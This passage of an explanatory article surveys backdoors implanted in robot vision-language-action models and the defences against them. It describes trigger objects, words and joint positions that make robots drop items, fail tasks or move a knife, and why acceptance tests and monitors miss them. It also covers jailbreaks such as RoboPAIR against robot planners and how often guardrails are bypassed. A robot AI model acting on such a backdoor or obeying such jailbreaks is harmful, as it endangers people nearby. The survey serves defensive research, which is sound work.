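# Defences for robot AI models and whether they stop backdoors implanted in training

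## How robot models work and what a backdoor in one does

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes in camera images, a plain-language instruction and often the positions of a robot's joints, and outputs movements for the robot. Developers start with a vision-language model, already trained on images and text from the web, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Google's RT-2 gave the class its name in 2023. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 89 works and finds that most recent models have three to seven billion parameters, while a newer group with under one billion runs on consumer graphics cards.

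Anyone can download several of these models and adapt them to a robot arm. Few users can find out what went into the training, and someone involved in it may have implanted a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be an object in view, a word in the instruction or a position of the arm. The robot does its job until the trigger occurs, and then it may drop what it is holding or carry off the wrong object. Researchers have proposed many defences for robots, from safety training to runtime monitors, but they designed many of these for honest mistakes or openly harmful instructions rather than for backdoors, which stay hidden until triggered.

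### From camera image to movement

Suppose the instruction is "Pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket." The model receives the instruction, the current camera images and the joint state, and returns a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk. The gripper is now closer to the can, and the model uses the new camera images and joint state to compute the next chunk. This repeats until the soup is in the basket or the attempt has failed. One complete attempt is called a rollout. In the evaluation of *rMuscle* (2026), a system for speeding up VLA models, a completed task typically took between 4 and 40 calls to the model.

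Kadam and Parsa write this in compact notation. At time t the robot's observation is o_t = [I_t, ℓ_t, q_t], where I_t is the images, ℓ_t the instruction and q_t the joint state. The model outputs a chunk of H actions, A_t = [a_t, …, a_{t+H−1}]. The trained model is the policy π(A_t | o_t), a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. For a typical single arm, each action is a list of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. A conventional low-level controller then turns these numbers into joint movements.

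Most VLA models use only the current observation and keep no record of earlier images, so a trigger that comes into view halfway through a task can change the robot's actions from the next call onwards. The model receives no new images between calls, so it cannot react to anything that happens while the robot carries out a chunk until the next call. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, call this period a visual "blind spot". Some systems shorten it by replacing a chunk before the robot has finished it, as *VoxelSBFL* (2026), a paper on predicting robot failures, describes.

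Defences also have little time to run. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 takes about 64 milliseconds to compute a chunk of 16 actions on a data-centre graphics card. A defence that ran a model like this ten times on altered copies of each image would take more than half a second per chunk, and the robot would have to stand still or move unchecked in the meantime.

People tend to forget that the joint state is also an input. It can include joint angles, the pose of the gripper and whether the gripper is open. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) sets out the different ways that models receive it. The model π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, receives it as text in the prompt. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of the open seven-billion-parameter model OpenVLA, receives it as continuous values among the language model's inputs, and GR00T N1 passes it straight to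 the part of the network that produces actions. A defence that inspects only pictures and words therefore does not check the joint state.

VLA models learn mostly by imitation. Training adjusts the network until, given what the robot saw at each moment of a demonstration, it is likely to output the demonstrated action. The trained network therefore contains no written rule for a task such as grasping a can that an inspector could read.

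### Models that move and models that plan

In older designs such as SayCan and Code as Policies, a language model picks steps or writes a small program, and separate software carries out the movements. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that this lets a person or a program examine the plan before the robot moves. An end-to-end VLA model goes directly from pixels to motor commands and need not produce a readable plan.

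Some systems fall between planners and VLA models. In Hi Robot, one model writes subtasks in plain language for a second model that moves the arm, and π0.5 predicts a text subtask before its actions. Models that write readable plans can still have backdoors. The agent in *BEAT*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, plans normally until a certain object appears in the scene, then keeps to the attacker's multi-step plan. A defence can check the plans such an agent writes, but with a VLA model it can check only the instruction, the images and the movements, unless it can look inside the network.

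### Where a backdoor can enter

A backdoor is something the model has learned, and an attacker needs access to some stage of the model's making to implant it. The better-known attack of confusing a vision system with a specially printed patch instead exploits weaknesses found in models trained without tampering.

Pooling demonstration data is one such stage. Robot demonstrations are expensive to collect, so laboratories share them. Open X-Embodiment, a standard collection, holds more than a million recordings from 21 institutions and 22 kinds of robot. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, the paper by Zhou, Xiao and colleagues that introduced the GoBA backdoor, identifies reliance on uncurated training sets as the vulnerability. An attacker can exploit it by contributing examples, without direct access to the model.

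Downloading a finished checkpoint, the file that holds a trained model's weights, carries a different risk. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls a base model before its release but cannot see the data users later adapt it with. Liu and colleagues also treat other third-party components as suspect, including adapters, which are small files of extra weights that modify a base model.

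The remaining entry point for a backdoor is a paid fine-tuning service, which many users turn to because they lack the hardware to train a large model. *BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) singles out this arrangement because the provider runs the whole training process and the customer sees little of it.

The defender's options also depend on where the backdoor entered. A customer who sent a public base model to a fine-tuning service can still download the original and compare it with the model they got back. Someone who downloaded a compromised base model has no earlier version to go back to. A laboratory that trained on pooled data has all the weights and training examples but does not know which examples to distrust.

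### Four backdoors that serve as test cases

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks for a single robot arm. It has 40 main tasks in four suites of ten. LIBERO-Spatial tests whether the robot understands where objects are. In one task, it must pick up the black bowl between a plate and a ramekin and put it on the plate. LIBERO-Object varies the objects the robot must handle, and LIBERO-Goal varies the goal ("Open the middle drawer of the cabinet"). LIBERO-10, also called LIBERO-Long, contains longer tasks, such as putting two groceries into a basket. Good models now complete about 97 or 98% of these tasks, so LIBERO is poor for ranking them but convenient for studying backdoors, because when a model fails a task, something has usually interfered with it.

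The BadVLA backdoor makes the robot fail its task. In the best-known version, the trigger is a plain patch in the camera image. When the patch is visible, the arm moves away from the objects it should be handling, and the attacker does not care where it goes. On the LIBERO-10 task suite, the compromised model completed 95.0% of tasks without the patch and none with it. *BadVLA* also tests a red mug and a red stick as triggers, which cut success on the same suite to 0% and 5% respectively.

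GoBA redirects the robot when a trigger object is present. If its main trigger, a box with a toxicity label, is on the table, the robot picks up the box and sets it down on the right-hand side, whatever the instruction was. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues found that the robot reached this goal in 97.0% of triggered inputs, with no loss of performance on clean inputs, which contain no trigger. The arm approaches, grasps, lifts and places the box with ordinary motions. A real-robot demonstration in *TMT* (2026), a paper on backdoor detection, shows why such redirection is worrying. The robot was instructed to put a carrot in a pot, but with an eggplant on the table as the trigger, the arm took hold of a knife and moved it towards the middle of the workspace.

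The DropVLA backdoor makes a robot open its gripper, though the robot may have been doing everything right until then. In the version that defenders test against, the trigger is the word "carefully" in the instruction together with a red dot in the image. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *DropVLA* that the visual part of the trigger alone produced the action in 98.67 to 99.83% of cases, within 0.05 seconds. This is a nuisance if the robot is holding a can of soup, but dangerous if it is holding a knife or a pan of hot oil. A monitor that needs even a few more camera images to detect the problem will be too late.

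INFUSE also makes the task fail, and its trigger is an everyday object such as a blue mug. It is distinctive because it still worked after the user had fine-tuned the model on clean data. After this fine-tuning, Zhou, Wei and colleagues measured attack success rates of 95.3% on LIBERO and 79.8% on real robot tasks.

There are other possibilities besides these four. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is the arm's starting joint positions, so nothing unusual appears in the room or the instruction.

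### Why acceptance tests miss them

A buyer who wants to know whether a robot model works will give it tasks and count the successes. A backdoored model passes. The test runs in *TMT* used OpenVLA-OFT models on LIBERO-10 and gave these success rates:

| Backdoor | Success on clean rollouts | Success on triggered rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| GoBA | 95.0% | 0.4% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% | 0.0% |

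The buyer sees only the clean success rates in the left-hand column. An uncompromised model might score a point or two higher, but 100 rollouts can't reliably detect a gap that small, because the standard error is already about two points when the true success rate is 95%. Ten thousand clean rollouts would measure the clean success rate precisely but still reveal nothing about the trigger. Liu and colleagues conclude that clean-task performance does not establish trustworthiness, since attackers aim to preserve that performance.

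Adding odd objects to the scene and watching for failures is of limited help to a buyer looking for a backdoor, because the range of possible triggers has no obvious end and uncompromised models also fail easily. Kadam and Parsa describe a test suite, LIBERO-PRO, in which the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell from above 90% to zero when objects were slightly away from their training positions. In another, LIBERO-Plus, changing the camera angle or starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%. If a model fails when there is a strange mug on the table, it may therefore have a backdoor or may just be brittle. Telling the two apart would require running an uncompromised model on the same scene, and most buyers do not have one.

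### How to read the numbers

Papers on backdoors and defences use a few measures, and an invented example shows how they relate. A tester runs 100 clean and 100 triggered rollouts on a suspect model while a detector monitors it. For comparison, the tester runs the same scenes on a reference model known to have no backdoor.

| Number of rollouts in which … | Clean (of 100) | Triggered (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
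| the suspect model completes the task | 94 | 3 |
| the reference model completes the task | 96 | 95 |
| the suspect model reaches the attacker's goal | 0 | 80 |
| the detector raises an alarm | 6 | 85 |

The success rates are 94% and 3%. The attack success rate, meaning how often or how far the trigger produces the attacker's result, depends on whose definition one takes. The simplest counts failures: in *FlowHijack* (2026), another backdoor paper, it is the share of triggered tasks that fail, here 97%. BadVLA and INFUSE use a formula that also penalises a backdoor for spoiling clean performance:

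attack success rate = (1 − suspect triggered success ÷ reference triggered success) × (suspect clean success ÷ reference clean success), with a ceiling of 100%.

The example gives (1 − 3/95) × (94/96), or 94.8%. A loss of clean performance lowers the score, which is why the patch version of BadVLA scored only 98.2% on LIBERO-10 even though every triggered rollout failed. If the attacker wants a particular outcome, as in GoBA, only the 80 rollouts in which the robot did what the attacker intended count. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues therefore sort triggered rollouts by whether the robot touches nothing, tries for the attacker's goal or achieves it.

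A backdoor's measured success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark of attacks, uses separate success rates for different kinds of backdoor. BadVLA scores near 100% for causing failure, while a backdoor that has to make the robot complete a long sequence of actions chosen by the attacker averages 28.07% on LIBERO-10. The gap between these rates overstates the difference in danger, because a robot that fails to complete the attacker's sequence has probably not completed the user's task either.

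The detector's detection rate is the share of triggered rollouts that raise an alarm, here 85%, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean rollouts that do, here 6%. *TMT* uses the same definitions under slightly different names and counts a rollout as flagged if any model call raises an alarm. If a rollout takes 40 calls and false alarms are independent, a 6% false-alarm rate per rollout allows only about one false alarm in 650 calls. The defender calibrates the alarm threshold on examples of normal operation, and lowering it raises both rates.

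Tests with equal numbers of clean and triggered rollouts understate the share of alarms that would be false in real use, where triggers should be rare. If one rollout in a thousand contained a trigger, the detector in the example would raise about 60 false alarms per thousand rollouts and catch the real event 85% of the time, or about 70 false alarms for each true one. Operators tend to switch off a detector with that ratio. A detection rate also doesn't show how soon the alarm came. *TMT* reports this delay separately, as the number of model calls between the trigger's appearance and the first alarm, and against DropVLA the delay may matter more than the rate.

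### What the defender has to work with

Defences assume different things about what the robot's owner knows and can reach, and a comparison that ignores this is not worth much. The items that matter most are these:

- The weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Whoever has them can train the model further or alter it. A customer whose robot calls a model in the developer's cloud does not.
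- The activations, the numbers the model computes in its internal layers while it processes an input. Access to the weights normally brings these along, provided the robot's software lets a monitor read them in time.
- Clean rollouts, for calibration or for training a detector. It makes a difference whether these cover the tasks the robot will later do or only a few others.
- A trusted reference model, similar to the suspect one but known to have no backdoor. Researchers have one because they made the backdoored copy themselves.
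- The trigger, or at least some recorded examples of triggered behaviour. An owner who had this could simply test for it, and in practice nobody hands it over.

The detector in *TMT* needs the model's activations and trusted clean rollouts. It works without access to the trigger, triggered training examples or a reference model. *TrustVLA* (2026), a defence against visual triggers, also uses the model's internal signals and needs only a small set of clean examples.

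Clean rollouts are probably the easiest item to get, but an owner who does not know the trigger cannot guarantee that a rollout is clean. In *TMT*, a rollout counts as clean if no trigger was present, whether or not the robot succeeded. White patches and toxicity labels are unlikely to turn up in an office kitchen by accident, but a blue mug used as a trigger may have been on the counter the whole time.

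## Safety alignment: training the policy to avoid harm

Safety alignment is further training meant to make a policy avoid harmful behaviour. The aligned policy computes each action chunk the same way as before, so alignment adds no delay when the robot runs, and the owner doesn't have to install and run a second system. The policy can also avoid a danger from the start of a task, whereas a monitor that checks one movement at a time can do little except change that movement or stop the robot.

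Some hazards are also hard to put into rules. A programmer can forbid the gripper from entering the space around a vase, but it is much harder to write a rule for a knife that lies half over the edge of a table and falls when the robot bumps a table leg. In training, someone only has to recognise the accident after it happens, and the policy learns from many attempts which movements tend to lead to it. Imitation teaches little of this, because people who record demonstrations mostly do the task well and seldom show what to avoid.

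### SafeVLA: a budget for accidents

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, describe their work as the first systematic attempt to train a VLA model this way. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks over and over, here in simulation, and training makes the actions that earned reward more likely. They state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, which adds costs to the reward and puts a limit on each:

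maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t c_{i,t}] ≤ b_i for every hazard i

Here r_t is the task reward at step t, and c_{i,t} is 1 if the robot commits hazard i at that step and 0 otherwise. The budget b_i caps the expected total for that hazard. E is the average over rollouts, and the discount γ = 0.99 makes later steps count slightly less.

Training needs a single quantity to improve, so the method uses reward minus λ times cost. The Lagrange multiplier λ works as the price of a violation, and it changes during training:

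λ ← λ + α (measured cost − b), never below zero

Suppose the limit is 2.3 violations per rollout and the policy averages 12.3. With the paper's step size α of 0.035, one update raises the penalty weight λ by 0.35. λ keeps rising until the average drops below 2.3, then falls, which leaves the policy freer to pursue the task. In the navigation task, average violations usually fell below the limit within about a million of the 15 million training steps. Zhang and colleagues also tried fixed values of λ, and none that met the same limit reached as high a success rate.

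The researchers first defined five hazards that count as unsafe: getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a tight corner, hitting something that has just left the camera's view, damaging fragile things near the target, making a precariously placed object fall, and touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. To elicit these accidents, they used 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 object models. After constrained training, they tested the policy in houses it had not encountered.

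Written rules define the five hazards, and the simulator checks these rules using the positions of all objects. The policy learns to avoid the hazards from camera images alone. This is useful, but less of an achievement than learning to avoid hazards that nobody listed.

The starting point was SPOC, a model that learned by imitation to control a mobile robot with an arm. The main comparison is FLaRe, which fine-tunes the same model with reinforcement learning for task success only. A variant of FLaRe also subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each safety violation. Each cell below gives the success rate, then the average cost (the number of violations per rollout).

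| Method | Find an object | Pick it up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 43.0% / 13.5 | 86.0% / 10.3 | 14.0% / 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2% / 12.4 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 60.5% / 43.4 |
| FLaRe with safety penalty | 75.0% / 4.8 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 45.0% / 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% / 1.9 | 92.8% / 0.4 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

The 83.58% reduction in safety cost relative to FLaRe is calculated from the total across the three tasks. Success rates did not fall, which addresses the common concern that a cautious robot won't complete its tasks. However, the robot still committed eight violations per attempt on the combined task, which is a lot for a robot used in a home kitchen.

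The elicitation step mattered a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training in simple one-room scenes without the planted hazards, the navigation cost rose from 1.9 to 5.0, slightly worse than with the fixed penalty, and success fell to 64.5%. The constraint was the same in both runs, but the policy met fewer accidents in the simpler scenes.

The evidence that the caution generalises is mixed. In scenes where the goal was practically impossible, the aligned policy had an average cost of 2.2, against 71.7 for FLaRe, so it tended to fail more safely. GPT-4 also searched recorded rollouts for new kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as hitting walls or getting stuck in doorways, and the aligned policy's total cost on these was 0.5, against 11.1 for FLaRe. But the original five rules already caught between 95% and 100% of the violations in each new category, so the hazards were mostly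 not new. For physical robots, the paper provides only videos of one pick-up task, with no measured rates.

*VLSA* (2025), which proposes an action filter, a separate controller that alters unsafe movements, raises a more basic objection. Reinforcement learning trades safety against reward, and nothing enforces the safety limit once the robot is at work. The limit also applies only to the average cost. With a limit of 2.3, a policy could have a catastrophic rollout with a cost of 100 once in every hundred attempts and still comply, provided the other 99 had low enough costs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, rollouts with a cost above 10 disappeared after alignment, which is reassuring about the scenes tested but doesn't guarantee the same result in others.

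### ShieldVLA: learning which states can still be kept safe

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, try to fix the averaging. They borrow from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory concerned with whether a system can still avoid trouble from where it is now. Each state s has a safety margin ℓ(s), positive when the state is safe and negative when the robot is violating a constraint. The value of a state is then

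V(s) = max_π min_t γ^t ℓ(s_t)

that is, the worst discounted margin the robot will encounter if it behaves as safely as possible from now on. A cart rolling fast towards a wall may still be half a metre away, with a positive margin. If it can neither brake nor turn in time, its value is already negative.

ShieldVLA trains a second network, the safety critic, to estimate this safety value for each observation and action. When the critic rates the policy's action as safe, training updates the policy to increase task reward, with no safety penalty. Otherwise, training updates the policy only to raise the action's safety value. After training, the robot runs the policy without the critic.

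The critic needs a margin for every camera image, but the images aren't labelled with one. Tayal and Nambi use a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to rate each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room there is to manoeuvre. They take a weighted sum of the ratings, then calibrate it against a single label per rollout that records whether anything unsafe happened.

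They compared the result with SafeVLA in five simulated settings. They counted a rollout as a success only if the robot reached the goal with no violation, which is a stricter measure than the success rate in *SafeVLA*.

| Setting | SafeVLA: success / cost | ShieldVLA: success / cost | Cut in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car | 22% / 2.66 | 32% / 1.30 | 51% |
| Wheeled robot | 34% / 14.6 | 54% / 6.90 | 53% |
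| SafeVLA's navigation task | 59% / 1.82 | 68% / 1.44 | 21% |
| SafeVLA's combined task | 34% / 8.98 | 49% / 5.50 | 39% |
| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle | 34% / 13.4 | 45% / 3.50 | 74% |

Tayal and Nambi report an average cut of 57%, but the five cuts in their table average about 47%, or 55% if the costs are added up first. Every setting did show a cut, though, and the three training runs per setting varied little compared with the gap to SafeVLA.

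It is less clear what produced the improvement. When Tayal and Nambi used the critic as an ordinary penalty instead of a switch on the wheeled robot, cost was 7.8, compared with 14.6 for SafeVLA and 6.9 for the full method, while success stayed at 33%. Most of the reduction in cost therefore appeared without the switch, which mainly raised success. In another test, they replaced the image ratings with a plain signal for collision or no collision. This lowered cost on the wheeled robot (to 2.8) and the arm (to 1.2) but greatly reduced success. On SafeVLA's combined task, however, success was higher with the collision signal than with the ratings (60% against 49%).

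### Whether the scores respond to danger

People who use a vision-language model to judge safety assume that its score drops because a hazard is approaching. Two papers on simulated driving, both by Samuel Tetteh and Cody Fleming, give reasons to doubt this. Tetteh and Fleming used CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a caption, to compare each camera image with captions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier."

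*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) used CLIP scores to give a bonus for safe-looking scenes and to add a term to the update of the Lagrange multiplier. It counted a rollout as catastrophic if its cost exceeded four times the budget. The share of catastrophic rollouts fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest driving setting, rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest, and did not detectably change in the middle one. Some of the gain in the hardest setting may have come from cars that barely drove, since 28.6% of rollouts there had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without CLIP.

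They then looked for advance warning in a racing simulator and found none. No score rose in the 40 steps before a collision, not even the score for captions about danger. The extra term in the multiplier update also had almost no effect. Even with a perfect hazard detector, the timing of the warnings would have been lost, because the update used an average over a whole round of training.

Their October paper, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), examines what such a score measures instead. CLIP's safety score fell for about 20 steps before contact. But it fell by 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far away and by only 0.34, not clearly different from zero, when it was near. Negating the four "safe" captions hardly changed the result. The most likely explanation is that the score reflects whether the image looks like a racing car on a track, and it falls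 because a car has often gone crooked before it crashes.

The most awkward result for this line of work comes from a control experiment in which Tetteh and Fleming replaced the changing confidence score that scaled the safety bonus with a constant. The rate of catastrophic rollouts was 28.1% with no vision-language model, 19.2% with the real score and 17.6% with the constant. The experiment was too small to show that the last two rates are equal, but a policy can evidently become safer without any information about what is in front of it.

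None of this tests ShieldVLA directly. Its ratings come from a newer model that answers specific questions about obstacles, and they go through a calibration step that CLIP's scores did not. But in Tayal and Nambi's own test on difficult images from before contact, the best version of the score ranked an unsafe image as more dangerous than a safe one only 60.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. ShieldVLA does reduce violations in simulation, but there is little evidence that it does so by recognising danger early. Training with shuffled or constant ratings would be a simple way to test this.

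### SafeDojo: practising inside a video model

Reinforcement learning requires letting the robot make mistakes, which can cause damage on real hardware. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead trains the policy in a world model, here a video generator that predicts what the camera would show if the robot carried out a given action chunk. The policy proposes eight actions, the world model generates the next eight frames, and the policy continues from there. One small network scores task progress from the frames. Another uses the world model's internal state and the proposed actions to estimate the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step.

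For each starting image and instruction, the policy runs 16 imagined rollouts. The cost of a rollout is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so hundreds of harmless steps do not dilute a brief but likely collision. A Lagrange multiplier then balances cost against task progress, as in SafeVLA, with a cost limit of 0.2.

*SafeDojo* based its collision estimates on 1,500 simulated rollouts per task suite, half with collisions, and used no unsafe data from real robots. On held-out data, the contact network scored between 0.91 and 0.97 at separating dangerous from harmless steps, where guessing would score 0.5. This is much better than ShieldVLA's image ratings, though the tests differ and the task is easier for a network trained on labelled collisions.

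The main benchmark is SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with obstacles added. A rollout counts as a safe success if the robot completes the task without touching the obstacle. With obstacles close to the target, as in training, SafeDojo reached 53.25%, SafeVLA's method 45.00%, and a model fine-tuned only on collision-free demonstrations 39.00%. When the obstacles were farther away but in the robot's path, a layout none of the policies had trained on, SafeDojo had almost no advantage over SafeVLA's method, scoring 49.62% against 49.50%.

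On a real Franka arm with a box in the way, each method had 50 attempts across five tasks. SafeDojo completed 35 safely and SafeVLA 18. A method that also trained in a world model, but only for task success, completed 33 attempts, 11 of them without touching the box. The samples are small, but the gap is wide. The results also lend some support to training over filtering, since the action filter from *VLSA* had only 8 safe successes.

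*SafeDojo* acknowledges several limits. Its contact network classifies contact only as collision or no collision, so a light touch and a hard blow count the same. Prediction errors build up as an imagined rollout gets longer. The trained policy stayed within its cost budget in imagined rollouts, but this does not establish that it would in a real room. The paper recommends adding runtime monitoring and human oversight.

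### Backdoors and behaviour that training never observes

All three methods penalise what the policy does during practice. If the trigger never appears in practice, a backdoored policy behaves well there, so the methods have nothing to penalise.

A rare trigger would barely change the average cost. If it appeared in one training rollout in a thousand, and the robot incurred a cost of 71.7 each time, as FLaRe did on its impossible tasks, the average would rise by 0.07. SafeVLA's limit for navigation is about 2.3, so the constraint would still be satisfied and λ would not rise.

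Safety alignment has its best chance of exposing a backdoor when training deliberately elicits unsafe behaviour. Varied household scenes could well contain a blue mug, INFUSE's trigger, and the attack could then show up during training. The word "carefully" together with a red dot, or one particular starting position of the arm, is much less likely to come up by chance, and the owner would not know to include it.

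The safety cost must also register the behaviour, so observing it may not be enough. Under GoBA, the robot can move the labelled box without breaking any of SafeVLA's five rules, and SafeDojo's contact network detects only collisions with obstacles. Reinforcement learning could still discourage the behaviour, but only because the robot would earn less task reward for not doing its job.

ShieldVLA's critic has the same limitation. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that it can learn the boundary of the safe region only from states the policy visits during training. After training, the robot runs without the critic, so nothing checks the policy's actions when a trigger appears.

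SafeVLA's caution may not carry over to a backdoored model, and Zhang and colleagues did not test one. Their policy did little harm when it failed at unfamiliar, impossible tasks, but it had no backdoor, and its learned caution was still working. A backdoor is also a learned response, and it may override the caution as easily as it overrides the task.

SafeVLA's training ran on eight H100s, which are expensive data-centre graphics cards, so many owners would have to use a fine-tuning service, which could implant a new backdoor. Safety training changes the weights, so it might damage an existing backdoor even if the trigger never appears in the training data, but INFUSE's backdoor survived clean fine-tuning, which is a reason not to count on this.

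## Runtime monitoring: guardrails, action filters and failure detectors

A runtime monitor runs beside the policy after training has ended. It inspects the instruction, the plan, the proposed movement or the activations, and can raise an alarm or block a movement before the robot makes it. Robotics used such checks long before it used language models. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes shielding, in which a supervisory layer prevents a learned controller from taking particular actions.

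Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that the safety check should be separate from the policy. With safety training alone, nothing checks the policy's decisions before they reach the motors. A separate check that independently measures how close the gripper is to someone's hand can stop the arm whether the policy has misread the scene, followed a malicious instruction or responded to a backdoor trigger. Engineers can also test the check alone, which is much easier than testing a network with billions of parameters. If the robot moves from a warehouse to a care home, its owner can replace the check's rules without retraining the model.

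No single runtime check covers every hazard. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a robot hands someone a knife. A filter that checks only distances and joint limits can't detect this danger, while a language model that can detect it is too slow to prevent a collision. Ramnauth and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between how broadly a guardrail applies and how strongly it is enforced. Designers have therefore built guardrails to catch forbidden plans, action filters to catch unsafe motion, and failure detectors to catch accidental failures.

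### Guardrails: checking the plan

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which protects robots that use a language model as their planner. The model writes each plan as a list of commands, such as going to a place or inspecting an object. RoboGuard mainly defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something it would normally refuse.

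Before the robot starts work, its designer gives RoboGuard a few general rules in plain language, such as "do not harm anyone", and a description of the commands the robot accepts. As the robot moves, its mapping software updates a graph of places, objects and people. A second language model, the "root of trust", receives the rules and the graph but never the user's instruction, so a jailbreak prompt does not reach it. It goes through the rules one at a time and writes down what each means in the current scene.

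It writes these constraints in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen over time. In one of the experiments, a person was standing at a spot that the map labelled `ground_21`. In words, the constraint was "never go to ground_21, because there is a person there". In logic it was

`G(!goto(ground_21))`

where G means "always" and the exclamation mark means "not". Constraints can also concern the order of events. The robot may pass through a doorway but must not block it, so `G(goto(doorway_1) -> F(!goto(doorway_1)))` requires that whenever it goes to the doorway, it eventually leaves.

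The last step, control synthesis, uses conventional software rather than a language model. The software turns the combined constraints into an automaton, a small state machine, and checks the proposed plan against it command by command. If the plan satisfies every constraint, it goes ahead unchanged. If it breaks one, the published algorithm discards the whole plan and returns the safety specification instead, even though the aim is to depart from the planner's proposal as little as safety allows.

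Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposed. The proof does not cover whether the constraints are right, which still depends on a language model.

The evaluation covered seven harmful behaviours, including driving into a person and blocking an emergency exit, each tested in ten phrasings and three kinds of simulated environment, for a total of 210 attempts per attack. The strongest attack, RoboPAIR, uses another language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly until the planner complies.

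| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a fictional story | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with full view of the guardrail's workings | not applicable | 5.2% |

The robot could still do all ten safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, the guardrail cut RoboPAIR's successes from all 35 harmful prompts to none. The few failures in simulation came from missing constraints, for example when the root-of-trust model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. Removing that model's step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate in the office-building scenes from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, since it cannot write a constraint to protect a person who is missing from it.

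An independent comparison, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found much weaker performance. It attached each of six guardrails to the same simulated household agent and tested them on 300 harmful instructions, disguised with five jailbreak methods, and 300 safe ones. The table gives the results for text-only guardrails with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner.

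| Guardrail | How it decides | Attacks in which it never intervened | Attacks that ended in harm | Safe instructions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 41.9% | |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Trained classifier checks the instruction | 40.3% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| EMBGuard | Trained classifier checks the instruction | 32.1% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| MADRA | Several language models debate the instruction | 47.9% | 24.6% | 5.7% |
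| RoboGuard | Temporal logic applied to the plan | 92.7% | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules applied to each action | 79.9% | 31.6% | 3.7% |
| RoboSafe | Rules from a language model applied to each action | 22.5% | 15.1% | 74.9% |

Wang and colleagues ranked the guardrails by the average of five scores: two for defence, two for usefulness on safe tasks and one for speed. Llama Guard came first and RoboSafe last, and the order was the same with GPT-4o as the planner. The ranking depends heavily on weighting the five scores equally. Llama Guard did nothing in 40% of attacks but ranked first because it is fast and rarely interferes with safe tasks. RoboSafe prevented the most harm but would be useless in a home, because it blocked 91% of safe instructions with GPT-4o as the planner.

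RoboGuard's result is harder to interpret. With GPT-4o as the planner, it failed to intervene in 82% of attacks, yet the share that ended in harm fell from 47.7% to 23.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to RoboGuard sending rejected plans back to the planner. But they define a bypass as an attack in which the guardrail never intervened, so those attacks produced no rejected plans to send back. The results may differ from RoboGuard's original ones partly because the hazards were different. Its designers tested it on a wheeled robot among people, whereas the household instructions involve dangers such as fire, electric shock and poisoning.

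Guardrails also performed worse on the benchmark when they were given the camera image. With GPT-4o as the planner, EMBGuard missed 64% of attacks with the image and 33% without it when checking instructions, and Llama Guard missed 66% with it and 44% without it when checking plans. Wang and colleagues suggest that the image mostly contains harmless household objects, which dilute the warning signs in the text. This is a reason to doubt that a guardrail will notice a dangerous object in view.

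Some of these guardrails are also too slow for a VLA model that needs a new action chunk several times a second. RoboGuard's own processing took 7.6 seconds per task and RoboSafe's took 22.8, which may be acceptable when a robot plans once and then acts. The trained classifiers took under a second, and AgentSpec's fixed rules took almost no time. But a guardrail also needs a plan to check or a suspicious instruction to flag. When an end-to-end VLA model is told to put soup in a basket, there may be neither, so the guardrail would have nothing to block when a trigger object redirects the arm.

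### Action filters: limiting the movement

An action filter checks whether the robot's next movement would break a physical limit, regardless of the instruction. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it.

Suppose a gripper must stay at least 20 cm from a person's hand. If d is the distance between them in metres, then h = d − 0.20. The filter allows a movement only if

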